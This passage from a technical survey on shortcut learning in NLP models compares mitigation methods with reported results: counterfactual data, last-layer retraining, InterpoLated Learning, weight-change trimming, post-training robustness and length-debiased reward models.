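Here $n$ is the number of pairs with the feature, such as a particular word, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of them with a given label. If a word occurs in 100 pairs and 60 are contradictions, $z$ is about 5.7, which is very unlikely by chance. If it occurs in 10 pairs and 6 are contradictions, $z$ is 1.8, and about one such word in thirteen would have six or more contradictions by chance. The filter therefore works poorly on small datasets, where most words are rare.

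The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent. The generated data come from the version that worked best for each dataset, and the HANS column gives results for the models trained on MNLI.

| Training | Hard SNLI | Hard MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary loss | 80.3 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original data, product of experts | 82.9 | 77.5 | 63.4 |
| Generated data, ordinary loss | 82.8 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
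| Generated data, product of experts | 84.5 | 80.0 | 68.8 |

Better data and a product of experts gave similar gains, and combining them kept most of both. The HANS comparison is the least reliable, because each product-of-experts result comes from a single run and the ordinary model's scores with generated data had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Wu and colleagues also ran seven kinds of adversarial test, and the generated data raised average accuracy on all of them. This is better evidence than a gain on HANS alone that the model did not switch to another shortcut.

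None of this helps much when data are scarce, because the generator learned from hundreds of thousands of pairs. The final training sets had 744,326 pairs for MNLI and 927,906 for SNLI, about twice the original sizes. Newer language models can write sentence pairs without any such training, but the pairs GPT-4 wrote in the SNLI experiment described earlier had even stronger artifacts than the crowd workers' pairs, so someone would still have to filter the generated pairs.

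### Editing examples to change the label

People create counterfactually augmented data by changing an example as little as they can to make its label wrong. For instance, a premise about two children eating pizza entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." Replacing "eating" with "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it a contradiction. The unchanged text now occurs with both labels, so a model should learn to ignore it without anyone having to specify the shortcut.

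However, the unchanged part also contains legitimate evidence. He (2022), one of the researchers behind DRiFt, illustrates this in the talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* with two reviews, "The book is good" and "The movie is boring". A classifier that counts words learns that "book" is positive and "movie" is negative. Suppose people then add "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". "Book" and "movie" lose their weight because each now occurs once with each label, but "good" loses its weight for the same reason.

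Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proved for a simple linear model that counterfactual edits can do more harm than good if they change too little of the legitimate evidence. They then tested this with RoBERTa on real edits of SNLI, grouped by type, using 1,400 training examples per type. A model trained on examples where people had inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of the same kind. It scored 55.0% on examples where people had added or removed a negation, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples scored 69.3% on them. With the training set held at 1,400 examples, mixing in more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI.

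Joshi and He also varied the size of the training set, which few studies of shortcuts do. When they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, performance with edited data levelled off and ordinary data did better. They attribute this to crowd workers making the same few kinds of edit, while ordinary examples keep adding new kinds of evidence. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, edited data were about as good as ordinary data at 1,000 examples and worse than ordinary data at larger sizes.

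With little training data, the edited examples improved accuracy on new subject matter but strengthened the familiar shortcuts. Including the edited versions raised the share of contradictions from 52% to 66% among SNLI examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, and the share of entailments from 66% to 77% among examples with more than 90% word overlap. On tests where negation is misleading, models trained on edited data scored about 8 points lower than those trained on ordinary data. Both kinds of model got fewer than 10% of the HANS non-entailments right.

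Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that edited examples helped no more than a similar number of new ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust to challenge examples. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, as earlier research suggests, a team with a small budget may do just as well by collecting more ordinary data. Huang and colleagues saw more promise in having experts direct the edits at known shortcuts, which is closer to what McCoy and colleagues did with templates.

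### Retraining only the last layer

A model may learn the features it needs during ordinary fine-tuning but give them too little weight in its predictions. Last-layer retraining, also called DFR, therefore fine-tunes the model as usual, freezes everything except the output layer, and retrains that layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

For a three-label task, the output layer of BERT-base has 2,307 of the model's about 110 million parameters, so a small balanced set can be enough to fit it. The user must know the shortcut in order to build that set.

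*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares last-layer retraining with other methods, including their own, InterpoLated Learning, which the next part explains. The table shows the average accuracy of BERT-base over five runs, in percent, and the training time on MNLI.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS | Hours |
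|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 | 4 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 61.9 | 89.1 | 51.3 | 6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4 | 72.3 | 87.2 | 62.7 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 4 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 56.9 | 5 |

Last-layer retraining did slightly better than the product of experts in every column and took no longer than ordinary training. Its lead on the challenge sets was only one to three points, so the training time is the stronger reason to use it.

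These models were first trained on the full datasets, so last-layer retraining suits a team that has a large biased dataset and can build a small balanced one. If the whole dataset is small, fine-tuning may already have damaged the features the last layer needs, as it damaged RoBERTa's handling of word order in the few-shot experiments. Nobody seems to have tested last-layer retraining in that setting.

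A balanced set can also fall short because, as He explains, there are two kinds of shortcut feature. Some, like the title "Titanic" in a film review, have no bearing on whether the review is positive, so a model should ignore them. Others, like the word "not", affect the meaning, and a model has to combine them with the rest of the sentence. Word overlap is of this second kind. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on high-overlap MNLI pairs with equally common labels, still behaved differently on low-overlap pairs, because those pairs require other evidence that it had rarely or never seen.

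### Mixing the representations of two examples

InterpoLated Learning weakens the shortcut inside the examples that contain it. It works as follows:

1. Train a very small BERT on the task. Call the examples it gets wrong the minority and the rest the majority.
2. For each majority example in training, pick a random minority example with the same label.
3. Mix the main model's internal representations of the two, and train the main model to predict their shared label from the mixture.

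If $h_i$ is the representation of the majority example and $h_j$ that of the minority example, the mixture is

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,h_i + \lambda\,h_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The majority example therefore always supplies at least half. Suppose an entailment pair with complete word overlap meets an entailment pair that shares few words. The mixture carries a weaker sign of overlap, but its label is still entailment, so the model has a reason to look for what the two pairs have in common.

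Majority examples keep their full weight in the loss, so the effective sample size does not shrink as it does with a product of experts or re-weighting. That probably explains why the method lost only 0.3 points on MNLI. The method is also less sensitive to the choice of biased model. Replacing the tiny BERT with BERT-large lowered the HANS score only from 75.6% to 74.8%, whereas Sanh and colleagues' product of experts collapsed when its weak learner became too large. Using the main model's own early mistakes instead of a biased model gave 75.3%.

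Larger models also improved. T5-3B, which has three billion parameters, rose from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. On a collection of tests from new domains, BERT-base's average rose from 69.3% to 72.4%, while the three other methods compared gained less than one percentage point.

Korakakis and colleagues report that with 5% of the training labels wrong, ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI falls from 84.9% to 41.8%, while InterpoLated Learning keeps it at 64.8%. The drop for BERT is hard to believe, because so little noise should not halve a model's accuracy. Something else probably went wrong in that test.

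On small datasets, the method has the same weakness as a product of experts, because a model that has memorised the data makes no mistakes that could be used to identify the minority examples. Korakakis and colleagues used only full datasets.

### Trimming the weight change

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, leave training alone and edit the finished model. For each weight matrix they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. They then split the difference into simple components, ordered by size, with a standard method called singular value decomposition:

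$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors that give the component's direction, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. The method adds only the largest components back to the original weights. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning stores broad task knowledge in the large components and weaker, less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, in the small ones.

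The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion, and measured the gap between accuracy on examples that fit the shortcut and accuracy on counterexamples. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the components cut this gap by 23% to 68% across twelve combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, but the largest reduction within the two-point limit is 68%, or about threefold.

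Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, which is true of applying it. But they chose how many components to keep by measuring the gap on balanced validation data, which requires knowing which examples are counterexamples. A user without such data would have to guess how many to keep. For Gemma on MNLI, even the best setting removed less than a quarter of the gap.

Trimming may also work partly by undoing fine-tuning. To examine this, Sun and Troitskii put a marker on every negative film review in a training set and on no positive ones. The fine-tuned model followed the marker and scored 51% on a balanced test, while the original model scored 88%. Trimming brought accuracy back to 87%, but only by returning the model almost to its original state. They accept that some of the improvement on the natural datasets could have the same cause.

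This might be an advantage for few-shot fine-tuning. Like the penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, trimming could restore some of what fine-tuning has overwritten, though Sun and Troitskii did not try it on small training sets. Trimming may not suit LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that learns only a small low-rank change to each matrix. Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA did not lower the gap at matching accuracy, and suggest that it learns the task and the shortcut in the same few components.

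### Shortcuts in prompts and post-training

Large language models can also pick up shortcuts when they learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In GPT-3 experiments described in He's talk, a feature such as a punctuation mark perfectly predicted the sentiment label in the prompt's examples. GPT-3 did much better on test sentences that fit this pattern than on those that broke it. The gap shrank when the labels were the words "Positive" and "Negative" instead of 1 and 0, when some of the examples did not follow the pattern, and when the prompt had 32 examples instead of 8. These changes take almost no effort, but the results date from 2022 and may not hold for current models.

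Developers also shape how large models answer in a stage called post-training. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in the data for this stage and compared three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on single answers marked good or bad. The shortcut affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models, first at 10% and then at 90%.

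| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: good answers contain a certain word | 55.1, 56.7 | 77.5, 78.1 | 80.2, 80.7 |
| Mathematics: every correct answer lies between 1 and 5 | 53.8, 64.3 | 78.7, 77.9 | 80.0, 75.1 |
| Questions on a document: good answers contain a date | 39.9, 42.3 | 31.1, 30.2 | 30.4, 31.7 |
| Questions on a document: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9, 32.0 | 30.5, 30.1 | 30.2, 29.0 |
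| Questions on a document: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5, 10.8 | 30.9, 28.4 | 30.7, 20.0 |

Many of the planted patterns did no harm. One reason may be that a model writing free text can follow both the task and the pattern. It can solve a sum correctly and still include the word "the", whereas a classifier given a counterexample can output either the shortcut's label or the right one, but not both. The damage was worst where the pattern replaced the task, as when nearly all the training answers were "no answer". In that case, size gave no protection under supervised fine-tuning, and the 70-billion-parameter model fell to 7.0%. But under DPO and KTO the largest model held up best, at 33.3% and 31.2%.

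Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods are more robust in mathematics and that supervised fine-tuning is better for questions on documents. But DPO may have been stable because it hardly changed the models. They trained it for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, and supervised fine-tuning for three passes at 0.00002. DPO's scores at 10% on the document questions are consistent with this, as they were all between 30.5% and 31.1% whatever the planted pattern. The comparison does not include scores for the models before post-training, which would settle this, and it does not test a product of experts or re-weighting.

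### Where products of experts are still in use

The clearest use of the product of experts with large language models is in the reward models described earlier, where it counters the preference for long answers. A reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared, so each comparison is a classification with two labels. Suppose a length-only model gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being preferred, and the main model is undecided. In the standard product, the gradient on the main model's score has size 0.2 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.8 if they preferred the shorter one. In ordinary training it is 0.5 in both cases.

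Shen and colleagues applied the idea to Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers, which contain tens of thousands of comparisons. They scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that the score rose strongly with length. Their debiased model's scores were spread more evenly across lengths.

Length bias suits the method unusually well because the shortcut is known in advance, a small model can capture it, and counterexamples should be plentiful, since people often prefer the shorter of two answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a separate length model to fit a curve between length and reward, since the relation may not be linear. When the resulting reward model chose the better and worse answers for DPO, their lengths differed less than with other methods.

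In language understanding, product of experts and re-weighting are now used mostly as baselines. The 2025 papers on DBR, MiMu and InterpoLated Learning each compare their method with at least one of the two, on full datasets and mostly with BERT-base. Mathew's 2026 method, which borrows the name product of experts, also used a full training set. No published work appears to test product of experts or re-weighting on a large language model from 2025 or 2026 that learned a language understanding task from a few hundred examples.
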